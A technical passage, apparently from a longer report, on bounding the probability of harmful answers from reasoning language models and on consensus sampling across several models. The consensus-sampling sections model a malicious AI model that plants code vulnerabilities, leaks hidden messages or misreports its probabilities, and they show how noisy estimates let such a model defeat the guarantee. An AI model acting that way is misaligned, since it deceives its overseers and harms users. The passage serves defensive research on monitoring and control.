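The estimates mostly bound a harmful answer's probability from below, because an estimate comes out too low when the sample misses the rare traces that lead to a harmful answer. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but even a very small one doesn't show that the model is safe. To claim that, a company needs an upper bound.

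Counting harmful answers over many runs gives an upper bound on a harmful answer's probability for any reasoning model, even if the company hides the traces. Ruling out a probability above one in a million takes about three million runs without a harmful answer. Other methods for finding an upper bound either need something the tester doesn't have or fail on long traces.

*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) explains why upper bounds are harder to get than lower bounds. Finding some of a sum's large terms is enough to prove a lower bound, but proving an upper bound also requires showing that no other large terms exist.

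### Lower bounds from averaged logarithms

Importance sampling draws traces from a proposal q and averages the values w(z) = p(z, y|x)/q(z), whose mean is p(y|x). Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Therefore

log p(y|x) = log E[w(z)] ≥ E[log w(z)].

The right-hand side is the variational lower bound. It is below the true value by the average of ln(q(z)/p(z|x, y)) over traces from q. This average is a KL divergence between the proposal and the posterior, with the two distributions swapped from the last section.

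With this change of roles, the bound still holds when the proposal has gaps. Suppose a proposal in the toy case never produces complying traces but otherwise matches the posterior. Every trace then gives the same value, 0.0084, which is about half the true probability of 0.0174. As with under-coverage in the last section, we can't detect the missing half from these values because they are all equal.

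Averaging several values before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound. With K independent traces from q,

log p(y|x) ≥ E[log((w(z₁) + … + w(z_K))/K)].

This multi-sample bound approaches the true value as K grows. Zhao and colleagues show that sequential Monte Carlo gives a lower bound of the same type, which reduces to the multi-sample bound if the algorithm never copies or drops traces.

| Lower bound in the toy case | Value | Share of the true probability |
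|---|---|---|
| One trace from the model | 0.0034 | 20% |
| One trace from the proposal that draws each kind equally often | 0.0104 | 60% |
| 50 traces from the model | 0.0139 | 80% |

The values in the table are averages over many repetitions. A tester who draws 50 traces once gets a single estimate, which can be above or below 0.0174.

### How far a single estimate can miss

In the toy case, the estimate from 50 traces depends mainly on how many complying traces the sample includes.

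| Complying traces among the 50 | Chance | Average estimate | Estimate divided by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.0085 | 0.5 |
| One | 31% | 0.0263 | 1.5 |
| Two | 8% | 0.0441 | 2.5 |
| Three or more | 1% | 0.0642 | 3.7 |

The estimate is unbiased because the occasional high values offset the frequent low ones. But a tester who runs the test once will usually report about half the true probability.

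Markov's inequality limits how often an unbiased estimate can be far too high. The estimate is never negative and averages p, so if it reached 20p in more than one test in 20, those tests alone would push the average above p. In general, the chance that it reaches a × p is at most 1/a. Dividing any unbiased estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound with at least 95% confidence, even if the proposal is poor.

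Repeating the estimate gives a better lower bound on p. Each estimate has at most a 1/2 chance of being 2p or more, so the chance that five independent estimates are all that high is at most 1/32. Half of the smallest of the five is therefore a lower bound on p with about 97% confidence.

No similar limit keeps the estimate from falling far below the true value. Grosse and colleagues warn that an unbiased estimator of such a sum often gives values far too low in nearly every run and extremely large values in rare runs. For example, suppose one trace in a million always leads to a harmful answer and the rest never do. An estimate from 1,000 traces is then zero 99.9% of the time and about 1,000 times too high otherwise. Multiplying a zero estimate by 20, or by any other number, still gives zero, which is below the true probability.

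### No harmful answer in n runs

If each run gives a harmful answer with probability p, then n independent runs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is below 5% when p is above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A tester who sees n harmless runs can therefore give 1 − 0.05^(1/n) as an upper bound on p with 95% confidence. This bound is close to 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 runs.

This is a special case of the 1934 Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers samples that contain harmful runs. If x of the n runs are harmful, the bound is the value of p at which x or fewer harmful runs would have a probability of exactly 5%. The bound is about 4.7/n for one harmful run and 6.3/n for two. In the toy case, 17 harmful runs in 1,000 would give a bound of about 0.025, not far above the true value of 0.0174.

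*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided version to harmful replies. This version bounds p from above and below and splits the 5% between the two bounds, so the upper bound after n harmless runs is about 3.7/n. The paper also shows that the bounds do not improve steadily during a test. In one example, they jumped each time one of four harmful replies appeared.

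The method needs only sampling access and works for traces of any length. The runs must be independent and use the same prompt and settings. The result covers only harm as the judge defines it. The tester must fix n in advance, because someone who restarts the count after each harmful answer will eventually get n harmless runs in a row, even from a dangerous model.

This method needs many runs. At 2,000 tokens per trace, three million runs take six billion tokens. Even that many will usually fail to show that the probability is below one in a million if the true value is only slightly lower, because at least one run will probably give a harmful answer. If the true probability is one in ten million, all three million runs will be harmless about 74% of the time.

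Small tests give very loose bounds. Nazeri and colleagues allowed each test only 1,000 tokens in total, and their upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4% even though no sampled reply was harmful. One of these bounds, 26.4%, corresponds to 12 harmless replies.

Likelihood access does not remove this limit. A tester who draws 50 traces in the toy case, none of them complying, can compute the exact probability of the harmful answer after each one, and these probabilities will average about 0.0085. But up to 5.8% of the model's traces could be of a kind the sample missed, and the harmful answer could be certain after those traces, so the upper bound is above 6%.

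In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues compute statistical bounds on the probability of a catastrophic response over a distribution of multi-turn conversations, rather than for a single prompt. Their results cover DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, and commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4. For DeepSeek-R1, one set of cybercrime conversations had a lower bound above 70%, a rate high enough to establish easily by sampling.

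For rarer harm, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many replies a model will write to a prompt before the first unsafe one. Because an unsafe reply may not appear in any feasible number of samples, they use survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times that can outlast the study. Their method gives a lower bound on the waiting time, which is the kind of bound a safety claim needs. But the bound holds for a stated share of cases, so it is not guaranteed for a particular prompt.

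### Starting from a trace that led to the answer

If a tester has traces from the posterior p(z|x, y), averaging reciprocals gives an upper bound. The average of 1/p(y|x, z) over the posterior is

Σ_z p(z|x, y)/p(y|x, z) = Σ_z p(z|x)/p(y|x) = 1/p(y|x).

The tester averages the reciprocals from a few posterior traces and inverts the result. By Markov's inequality, the average reciprocal is rarely far too high, so its inverse is rarely far too low. But the estimate can be too high when the sample misses a rare kind of trace. In the toy case, ten posterior traces include no early refusal about 70% of the time, and the estimate is then typically around 0.042, or 2.4 times the true probability.

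This estimator, the harmonic mean, can be extremely loose even when the traces are exact posterior samples. Grosse and colleagues' method, bidirectional Monte Carlo, replaces the single large step from the posterior to the model's own distribution with many small ones. The intermediate distributions are proportional to p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)^β, with β between 0 and 1. Going from β = 0 to β = 1 gives a lower bound on average, and going from β = 1 back to β = 0, starting with an exact posterior sample, gives an upper bound. The two bounds converge as the number of steps grows.

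Zhao and colleagues developed a version for language models based on sequential Monte Carlo. They include one exact posterior sample among the K starting sequences and keep at least one copy of it through each round of copying. Without copying, the tester takes one posterior trace, draws K − 1 fresh ones from the model and averages p(y|x, z) over all K. The average logarithm of this estimate is at least log p(y|x). With K = 50 in the toy case, the upper bound is 0.0219 and the matching lower bound is 0.0139.

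When the model has just written an answer, the trace that produced it is an exact sample from the posterior over traces given that answer. This is because drawing a trace and then an answer gives the same joint distribution as drawing an answer and then a trace from its posterior. Section 4 described how including the trace that produced the wording biases estimates upward, and the same effect is useful here.

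The tester has no such trace for a harmful answer that nobody has seen. Waiting for one takes 1/p runs on average. By then, counting works nearly as well, since one harmful answer in 1/p runs gives an upper bound of about 4.7p. A trace from a steered model, or a handwritten one, is not a safe substitute. Grosse and colleagues point out that the harmonic mean is no longer an upper bound when the posterior samples are approximate, and can be too low if the sampler misses an important group.

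Even for an answer the model has written, the bound can be loose. If only one trace in a million makes that answer's exact wording likely, K must reach about a million before the bound gets close to the true value, unless the tester has a good proposal for the other traces.

Bidirectional bounds may be more useful for checking other estimators. Grosse and colleagues computed them on data simulated from three statistical models, which gave them the exact sample. Once the two bounds agreed to within about one nat (a factor of 2.7), the researchers treated the result as the true value and compared other methods with it. The same check could work for the marginal-sharpening methods in Section 4 if the tester had the model write an answer, kept its trace and computed both bounds. The check would cover answers the model tends to give, so its results would be only a rough guide to how the estimators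 behave on rare harmful ones.

### What a proposal can rule out

A steered model can produce harmful answers that plain sampling would almost never find, and the importance weights then give a lower bound on their probability. If the steered model produces none, the result is harder to interpret. A short calculation shows how much the tester can rule out without knowing how well the steered model covers the harmful transcripts.

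Suppose a share a of the n draws comes from the model itself and the rest from a steered proposal. Suppose also that the model writes a certain group of harmful transcripts with total probability r, and that the steered proposal never writes them. Each draw then falls in the group with probability a × r, so the chance that all n draws miss it is

(1 − ar)ⁿ ≈ e^(−arn).

This equals 5% when r is about 3/(an). With 10,000 draws, half of them from the unsteered model, the tester can rule out such a group only if its probability is above 0.0006. With 10,000 ordinary runs, the limit would be 0.0003. The draws from the steered model do not tighten the limit, so the combined proposal never gives a better upper bound on unseen harm than plain sampling.

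Mixing the two models at every token, as Angell and colleagues do, gives a far weaker guarantee. With a target share of 0.1 at each of 50 steered tokens, the only general guarantee is that the proposal gives a transcript at least 10⁻⁵⁰ times its probability under the target. With a guarantee that weak, no feasible number of samples could rule anything out.

The tester could get a much tighter upper bound with proof that the proposal covers every kind of harm. If the proposal gave each group of harmful transcripts at least 100 times the model's probability, n harmless draws from it would bound the total probability of harm at about 3/(100n). But the usual evidence for coverage is that the proposal produces many of the harmful transcripts people already know about. This is no evidence about kinds of harm that the tester doesn't know about and the proposal hasn't produced.

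### Adding up the safe answers

A tester with access to token probabilities can bound the probability of a harmful answer without sampling. The probabilities of all complete replies add up to one, so if the tester finds safe replies with a total probability of 0.7, the probability of a harmful answer is certain to be at most 0.3.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this with a tree of partial replies, for models that answer directly. The program repeatedly picks the most probable unfinished reply and runs the network once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. When a reply is complete, a fixed test, which the paper calls an oracle, classifies it as safe or harmful. The test can be a word list, a code scanner or a classifier, as long as it always gives the same verdict on the same text. At any moment,

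harmful mass found ≤ p(U|x) ≤ 1 − safe mass found.

In the worked example, a prompt asks for a command to list files, and commands that delete files count as harmful. After eight runs of the network, the program has found three safe replies with a total probability of 0.58 and one harmful reply with probability 0.09. The remaining 0.33 belongs to replies it has not resolved, so the probability of a harmful answer is between 0.09 and 0.42.

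The search stops when no unresolved reply has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that taking the most probable unresolved reply first reaches any tolerance in the fewest possible runs of the network. To save memory, the program can discard improbable branches, as long as it counts their probability as unresolved.

The tests covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 adversarial prompts for each of three kinds of harm. The goal was to decide whether each prompt's probability of a harmful answer was above 10%. For leaked email addresses, with replies of at most 16 tokens, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was below five percentage points for every model. For toxic text and insecure code, with replies of at most 32 tokens, the gaps were much wider. Qwen3-4B's average probability of a toxic reply was between 9%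 and 32%, and 104 of the 300 prompts stayed undecided.

Lowering the tolerance narrows the gap slowly. On insecure code, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced Qwen3-4B's average gap from 0.39 to 0.15 but increased the number of network runs per prompt from about 220 to 6,100. If that trend continued, reaching a gap of one in a million would take about 25 more tenfold reductions, each requiring about five times as many runs as the one before.

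The results depend heavily on the sampling settings. Those figures are for temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. With a temperature of 0.7, nucleus sampling at 0.8 and only the 20 most probable tokens, the average gap on insecure code was about 0.01 after roughly 300 network runs. Settings that concentrate probability on fewer replies make enumeration far more practical, but the resulting bound applies only under those settings.

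Adding up the exact probabilities of distinct sampled replies also gives guaranteed bounds, but BEAVER does better. On toxic text, it identified 7.6 times as many prompts with a harmful-answer probability above 10%, using less than a quarter of the network runs. Sampling tends to return the same probable replies repeatedly, and repeats add nothing to the total.

### Searching only for harm

Nazeri and colleagues use a similar tree to find harmful replies and prove lower bounds on their probability. They find a direction associated with harm much as Angell and colleagues found one for refusal, but they use 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt. The search scores each partial reply by its probability and by how closely its activations follow that direction, and expands the one with the highest score. When the test flags a partial reply as harmful, the search adds that reply's probability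 to the bound. If the direction is wrong, the search finds fewer harmful replies, but the bound is still valid.

They tested this on Phi-4 and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using the same 1,000-token budget as for the Clopper–Pearson bounds. For the Llama model at temperature 1, on one prompt about explosives, the lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and sampling gave an upper bound of 5.2%, a gap of five orders of magnitude. For Phi-4 on a similar prompt, the lower bound was around 10⁻¹⁴ and the upper bound was above 26%. The search also found an improbable token that reliably led to harmful replies when the model wrote it. A developer could use this finding in further training, but it doesn't show how much other harm remains.

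Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the search by Nazeri and colleagues and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts for each of two models and two kinds of harm. Out of 200 prompts, the search identified 51 with a harmful-answer probability above 10%, while BEAVER identified 92. The search gives no upper bound on this probability, so it could not show that any prompt was below 10%. The 10% threshold suits BEAVER, though. The search was designed for much rarer replies, and this comparison did not test it on them.

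Under many definitions, a reply that already contains something harmful stays harmful however it continues, so both programs can count all its continuations at once. A reply that starts out harmless could still become harmful, so the programs have to follow safe replies to the end, and the upper bound depends on these complete safe replies.

### Enumeration after a reasoning trace

Enumerating long traces barely tightens the bounds because each complete transcript has a negligible probability. If a trace has 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. A billion such transcripts, all safe, would lower the upper bound on the probability of harm from 1 to 1 − 2 × 10⁻³⁷. If the test reads only the final answer, the program also can't cut off harmful branches early, because no partial trace determines the test's result. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge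 that the search space grows very quickly as replies get longer.

For reasoning models, they avoid this problem by sampling the traces and enumerating only the answers. For each sampled trace z, BEAVER bounds p(U|x, z), the probability of a harmful answer after that trace. They drew 50 traces for each of ten prompts, giving 500 prompt-trace pairs for each model and kind of harm. Answers had at most 32 tokens. For each pair, they used BEAVER to try to establish whether the harmful-answer probability was above 10%.

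| Model and kind of harm | Above 10% | At most 10% | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, toxic text | 238 | 50 | 212 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, insecure code | 230 | 81 | 189 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, toxic text | 110 | 1 | 389 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, insecure code | 365 | 135 | 0 |

Of the 301 Qwen3 traces that ended in a decision to refuse toxic text, BEAVER could show that the probability of a harmful answer was at most 10% for only one. It was above 10% for nine, and the other 291 were undecided. The model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and each wording has too little probability for the search to resolve it. An upper bound on harm is therefore hard to get by enumeration, even when the trace is fixed and the model is probably behaving safely.

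Reading the trace also did not always reveal the risk. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at traces in which the model drafted code that passed the security test. For 22% of these traces from the DeepSeek model and 49% from Qwen3, the probability of insecure code in the answer was above 10%. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped just before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer continued the draft by adding that line.

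The bounds are certain for each sampled trace, but any conclusion about p(U|x) depends on which traces were sampled. For the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten insecure-code prompts had a harmful-answer probability above 10% after some traces and at most 10% after others. Even if BEAVER could show that a harmful answer was impossible after each of the 50 traces sampled for a prompt, the Clopper–Pearson bound would still allow up to 5.8% of the model's traces to be of a kind that the sample missed. All of those could lead to harmful answers, so the upper bound on the prompt's harmful-answer probability would be 5.8%, the same as from 50 ordinary runs with harmless answers.

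## Which safety guarantees survive without exact answer probabilities?

A safety guarantee survives if the software can enforce it using only samples, or using probabilities computed for traces the models have written. It can fail if the software puts estimated answer probabilities into a formula that needs exact ones. In consensus sampling, for example, one noisy estimate can make the algorithm return a harmful answer over 100 times as often as its theorem allows, but a small change in how the algorithm uses traces restores the guarantee.

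### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for harms that nobody can reliably detect by inspecting an output, such as a security hole planted in code or a secret message hidden in a picture. The method combines k models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. An answer counts as less suspicious if several models could have written it. For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

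1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under every model.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k.
4. Return y with a probability equal to this ratio.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 1. After R failed rounds, abstain.

Suppose there are two models, one of them safe, so k = 2 and s = 1. Each model gives one of three answers, two harmless and one harmful.

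| Answer | Safe model | Unsafe model | Chance of acceptance | Returned in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.3 |
| Harmless B | 0.399 | 0.2 | 0.668 | 0.2 |
| Harmful | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The unsafe model gives the harmful answer half the time, but a round of consensus sampling returns it only one time in 1,000.

For a set U of harmful answers, a model's risk is its probability of giving an answer in U. By the risk theorem, for any such U, the algorithm's probability of returning an answer from U is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

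In the proof, f(y) is the average of all k models' probabilities for y, and g(y) is the average of the s smallest. A round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y). The s models with the lowest risk have an average probability for y of at least g(y), because no s values can have a lower average than the s smallest. Adding up over all y in U shows that one round returns a harmful answer with probability at most the average risk of those s models. With R rounds, the probability is at most R times as large.

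The theorem covers every set U, so nobody has to define harm in advance. For a hidden message, U is the set of answers that decode to the message, and a safe model would write one of these only by chance. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the unsafe models can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits through each answer, or 4 bits when R = 15, though leaks can add up over many answers. The algorithm behaves as if the safe models wrote R answers and the unsafe ones could only influence whether it returns one of them, and which one.

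The price is abstention. The probability that a round returns anything is Z, the sum of g(y) over all answers, so the algorithm abstains with probability

(1 − Z)ᴿ.

In the example, Z is 0.501. With five rounds, the algorithm abstains about 3% of the time and returns the harmful answer with probability 0.0019, below the limit of 0.005. More rounds reduce abstention but raise this limit. For any number of rounds, the risk also stays below 1/Z times the average risk of the safest s models, a limit of about 0.002 here.

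If more than half of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap, the unsafe ones can't make the algorithm always abstain. For example, if two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstention after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, so 44 rounds are enough to bring it below 1%.

Real models may overlap much less. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) presented the algorithm that inspired consensus sampling. According to Kalai and colleagues, the experiments in that paper showed very little overlap even between models trained by the same method. The guarantee is also only relative to the safe models, so a jailbreak that works on every model will work on the combination too.

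### The assumption of exact probabilities

Step 2 needs the exact value of p(y|x) for each model. Kalai and colleagues assume that software can compute it token by token, which is true for models that answer directly. They add that the next-token probabilities must sum to one, so the software can check them and draw the answer from them itself. Otherwise, a malicious model could write one thing and report probabilities for another. No such check exists for answer marginals that a model's operator merely reports.

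Adam Kalai presented his and his colleagues' work in a talk for FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and called the ability to evaluate these probabilities "crucial". He did not discuss reasoning models or hidden traces, though he named rewinding and simulation among the tools for designing safe systems. He also said the method is of little use for harms that current models cause fairly often, since multiplying a 5% risk by ten gives a limit of 50%, which is too high to be useful. It suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause.

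### How an estimate breaks the guarantee

Suppose the unsafe model in the example writes a trace before it answers. The harmful answer has probability 0.001 after half of its traces and 0.999 after the other half, so its marginal probability is still 0.5. The software can't compute this marginal, so it draws one fresh trace from the unsafe model and uses the answer's probability after that trace. For simplicity, suppose the software knows the safe model's value exactly and runs a single round.

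The harmful answer comes up as a candidate with probability (0.001 + 0.5)/2 = 0.2505. If the fresh trace gives 0.999, the software accepts the candidate with probability 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If it gives 0.001, the two models seem to agree perfectly, and the software accepts the candidate with certainty. The average chance of acceptance is 0.501, so the software returns the harmful answer with probability

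0.2505 × 0.501 ≈ 0.125.

The theorem allows 0.001. The estimate is unbiased, but the algorithm divides by it, so an estimate that is too low raises the chance of acceptance far more than one that is too high reduces it.

Averaging over ten fresh traces lowers the probability to about 0.0014, still above the limit. An adversary could make averaging much less effective. Suppose the safe model gives a harmful answer one time in a million. The unsafe model gives it with the same probability after 99% of its traces but always gives it after the other 1%. With one fresh trace, the software returns the answer about five times in 1,000, which is 5,000 times the theorem's limit. With ten, the rate is still about 4.5 in 1,000, because 90% of the time none of the ten traces comes from that 1%.

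Noise in the safe model's value weakens the guarantee less than noise in the unsafe model's value. If the unsafe model's value is exact and the safe model's value is an independent unbiased estimate, the risk stays within the limit. But the software can't identify which model is safe, so it can't single out the unsafe model's value to compute more precisely.

Errors of a limited size would be tolerable. To reduce abstention, Kalai and colleagues suggest a variant that multiplies the chance of acceptance by 2ᴸ, capped at 1, which raises the limit on risk by the same factor. Similarly, if an estimated ratio were never more than twice the true one, the limit would at most double. Ensuring this would require estimates with a guaranteed relative error, which no efficient method provides for every prompt under standard assumptions.

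### Scoring the trace together with the answer

One fix is to treat the whole transcript as the output. The software draws a trace z and answer y together from one model, computes their joint probability p(z, y|x) under every model, and applies the usual acceptance rule. It can then discard the trace and return only the answer.

The risk theorem still holds with this change. The harmful outputs are now all transcripts that end in a harmful answer, and their probabilities under each model add up to p(U|x). The limit therefore applies to the true probability of a harmful answer, even though nobody has computed it.

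But the models' reasoning now has to match as well as their answers. If two models always answer "4" but never write the same trace, their transcripts don't overlap, so the algorithm always abstains. Joint scoring can never increase the overlap between two models, because summing the probabilities over traces can't move their distributions further apart.

Small differences in style can have the same effect. Suppose both models choose between two words at each of 1,000 points in the trace, independently each time. One uses each word half the time, and the other uses them 60% and 40% of the time. The overlap is 0.9 at each point but only about 0.0014 for the whole trace. With ten rounds, the algorithm would abstain almost 99% of the time. With 10,000 such points, the overlap would be below 10⁻²².

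Kalai and colleagues point out that this problem may be milder in real text. A good model that has adopted a punctuation convention tends to keep using it, even if it rarely adopts that convention. Two models could then choose a style at different rates but continue in the same way once they have chosen it. This helps only if both models use a similar range of styles, and models from different companies may not.

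Joint scoring also requires each model to score traces that another model wrote, which current commercial interfaces don't allow. If the models split text into tokens differently, the probability of a trace is itself a sum over all the ways to split it.

### Using bounds in place of estimates

The software can instead use bounds that make it more cautious when they are imprecise. For each candidate answer, it computes lower and upper confidence bounds on the answer's probability under every model. It then calculates the acceptance ratio with the s smallest lower bounds in the numerator and the average upper bound in the denominator. If all the bounds hold, this ratio is never higher than the exact ratio, and the theorem applies.

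Bounds sometimes fail. If fresh runs are used for each candidate and the chance that any of its bounds fails is at most δ, the limit on risk becomes

R × (average risk of the s safest models + δ).

The usual 95% confidence is far too low for this purpose. With δ = 0.05 and ten rounds, the extra term alone is 0.5. To protect against one-in-a-million harms, δ should be about one in ten million.

That level of confidence is practical for common answers but not for rare ones. For an answer that never appears in n runs, the upper bound at δ = 10⁻⁷ is about 16/n, compared with 3/n at 95% confidence. If two models would each write a harmless page of text word for word with probability 10⁻²⁰, software with exact values would always accept it. With 1,000 fresh traces from each model, the upper bound is at least 0.016, even with likelihood access, as the previous section explained. The lower bound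 can hardly exceed 10⁻²⁰, so the software would accept the page with probability around 10⁻¹⁸ and otherwise abstain.

Bounds therefore keep consensus sampling safe but make it useless for long free-form answers.

### Short lists of answers

Both repairs are easier to use when a model must choose from a short list of answers, such as five possible diagnoses or whether to approve or reject a piece of code. Most of the probability is then on answers common enough to estimate, and two models are more likely to agree. Kalai and colleagues suggest that chemical formulas and factual identifications may also have enough overlap, even though nobody can list all the possible answers in advance.

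Suppose two models both choose option A in 80% of 1,000 fresh runs, and each bound has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing. A standard inequality then puts each model's true probability of choosing A between 0.717 and 0.883. The software accepts A with probability 0.717/0.883, or 81%, compared with 100% if the exact probabilities were known and equal. A harmful option that the safe model chooses on average once in 1,000 runs has a lower bound of zero in almost every test, so the software almost never returns it.

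A simpler method avoids estimating probabilities. The software draws one answer from each of two models and returns the answer only if the two match. Kalai and colleagues call such a match a "jinx" and use it to explain the idea behind consensus sampling. A round returns y with probability p₁(y) × p₂(y), which can't exceed either factor. In the earlier example, a round would return the harmful answer with probability 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. The risk over R rounds is therefore at most R times the risk of the safer model. This bound requires only the ability to sample answers, so it holds for any reasoning model.

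If both models choose among three options with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, they agree in 66% of rounds. With a limit of five rounds, the software abstains about 0.5% of the time and uses at most ten runs instead of 2,000. With more than two models, the software can require all of them to agree, but then a single uncooperative model can force it to abstain.

Short lists of answers also limit how much a malicious model can hide, since a choice among eight options carries at most three bits. But essays and programs can't be chosen from a short list, and these are the outputs in which planted vulnerabilities and secret messages are hardest to detect.

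### One trace for each model

In the failure example, the software draws the answer after one trace and scores it after another. Using the same trace for both restores the guarantee. In each round, every model i writes a trace zᵢ. The software picks a model at random and draws an answer following that model's trace. It then scores the answer under every model using p(y|x, zᵢ), which the chain rule gives exactly, and applies the usual acceptance rule.

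The risk theorem still applies when each model's answer probabilities are conditioned on its trace. Once the traces are fixed, each model is a distribution over answers, so the chance of returning a harmful answer in a round is at most the average of p(U|x, zᵢ) over any group of s models. Averaging over the traces each model might have written turns each p(U|x, zᵢ) into that model's true marginal, p(U|x). The chance of returning a harmful answer within R rounds is therefore still at most R times the average p(U|x) of the safest s models.

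In the failure example, the unsafe model's trace now gives the harmful answer a probability of either 0.001 or 0.999. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is 0.001 in either case, so a round returns the answer with probability exactly 0.001. The adversary with the rare kind of trace also gains nothing, because the safe model's probability of one in a million is still the limit.

This method works well when models reason differently but reach the same answers. Two models that always answer "4" overlap completely, whatever their traces contain. It works less well when the answer depends heavily on the trace. Suppose each model settles on answer A in 60% of its traces and on B in the rest. The models have identical overall answer probabilities, but one trace from each model will lead to the same answer only 52% of the time. If the software draws new traces in each round, the chance of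 abstaining after ten rounds is below 0.1%. If it kept the first pair of traces for all ten rounds, it would abstain 48% of the time.

Joint scoring can work better than drawing separate traces when the models are nearly identical. If two copies of one model each settle on one of 100 equally likely answers during the trace, their transcript distributions overlap completely, but separately drawn traces lead to the same answer only 1% of the time. For long free-form answers, overlap is low under both methods, as it is for models that answer directly.

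Each round requires k traces, plus k scores for each candidate. Outsiders can't do this with current commercial models, but the companies that run them could. Each company would keep its model's trace private, supply the token probabilities of the answer that follows it, and continue from that trace when asked. The software can check that these probabilities add up to one and can itself draw the answer, so a malicious model can't misreport its distribution at this stage.

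Kalai and colleagues suggest another way to increase overlap, in which large models write short hints and a small, trusted model writes the answer. If the small model answers directly, its probabilities given the hints are exact. But the guarantee is only relative to the small model's risk after it reads the hints. In the toy case from the first section, some traces raise the probability of a harmful answer to 0.9. If a hint had the same effect on the trusted model, the guarantee would be useless.

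### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If no round succeeds, it selects up to s candidates with the highest chances of acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the k − s largest model probabilities, then returns the candidate with the highest total.

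The limit on risk gains a second term:

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ(U),

where ρ(U) is the probability that this fallback returns a harmful answer. The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. This is true only if R is large compared with 1/Z. With an overlap of 0.001 and ten rounds, the algorithm uses the fallback 99% of the time, and the bound says almost nothing.

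The experiments simulated unsafe models by altering the output distributions of safe ones. Averaged over all settings, Reliable Consensus Sampling returned an answer from a safe model in 77.4% of cases and from an unsafe model in 22.6%. Ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 75.8% of cases, returning an answer from a safe model in 12.6% and from an unsafe model in 11.7%. A larger share of the new method's answers therefore came from safe models, but a user would receive an unsafe model's answer almost twice as often as with the original.

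Both methods need exact values of p(y|x). With estimates, the fallback also favours candidates whose chances of acceptance are overestimated, because it chooses those with the highest estimates. Drawing one trace per model would preserve the first term of the bound but would not improve the fallback's guarantee.

### Staying close to a trusted model

Vyas and colleagues wanted to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. Their standard compares the model with a safe model trained without access to the work C. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every such work,

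p(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y|x) for every answer y.

The max-divergence between the model and the safe model is the base-2 logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities they give the same answer. If it is at most k (here a number of bits, not of models), summing over all answers that closely resemble C shows that the model copies C at most 2ᵏ times as often as the safe model would by accident. If the safe model would copy C with probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ and k is 20, the model copies it with probability at most 2⁻³⁸⁰. If the user pastes C into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model will repeat it too, so the standard allows the model to do the same.

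To build such a model, developers can split the training data into two parts so that each work is in only one, train a model on each part, and sample where the two models agree. This corresponds to consensus sampling with s = 1. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) calls this a black-box construction because it works with any training algorithm.

A second algorithm, CP-k, draws an answer from an ordinary model and returns it only if its probability under that model is at most 2^κ times its probability under each safe model. Otherwise, it draws again. If a draw passes with probability ν, each returned answer is at most 2^κ/ν times as likely as it is under any safe model. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) notes that nobody can compute ν exactly, but repeated runs estimate it well. For a reasoning model, the test is the hard part because it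 compares the answer's marginal probabilities under two models.

Vyas and colleagues demonstrated CP-k on an image generator. They added many copies of two pictures to a standard set of training images, and the ordinary model learned to reproduce both. Each of the two safe models had seen only one of the pictures and reproduced it. CP-k combined the three models to protect both pictures, even though each model had memorised at least one of them.

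The same inequality can protect against other kinds of harm. If a trusted model gives harmful answers one time in a million and k is 10, the new model gives them at most about one time in 1,000. A reasoning model can enforce such a limit on whole transcripts, since p(z, y|x) can be computed exactly for both models. If p(z, y|x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(z, y|x) holds for every trace, summing over traces gives the same limit for the answer. The divergence between transcripts is therefore at least as large as the divergence between answers, so any limit on the first also holds for the second.

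It can also be much too strict. In the joint-scoring example, one model uses two words equally often, while the trusted model uses them 60% and 40% of the time. Over 1,000 choices, the first model's transcripts are typically about 29 bits more likely under that model than under the trusted one, even if the answers are identical. A threshold that lets typical transcripts through would allow harmful answers to become over 500 million times as likely.

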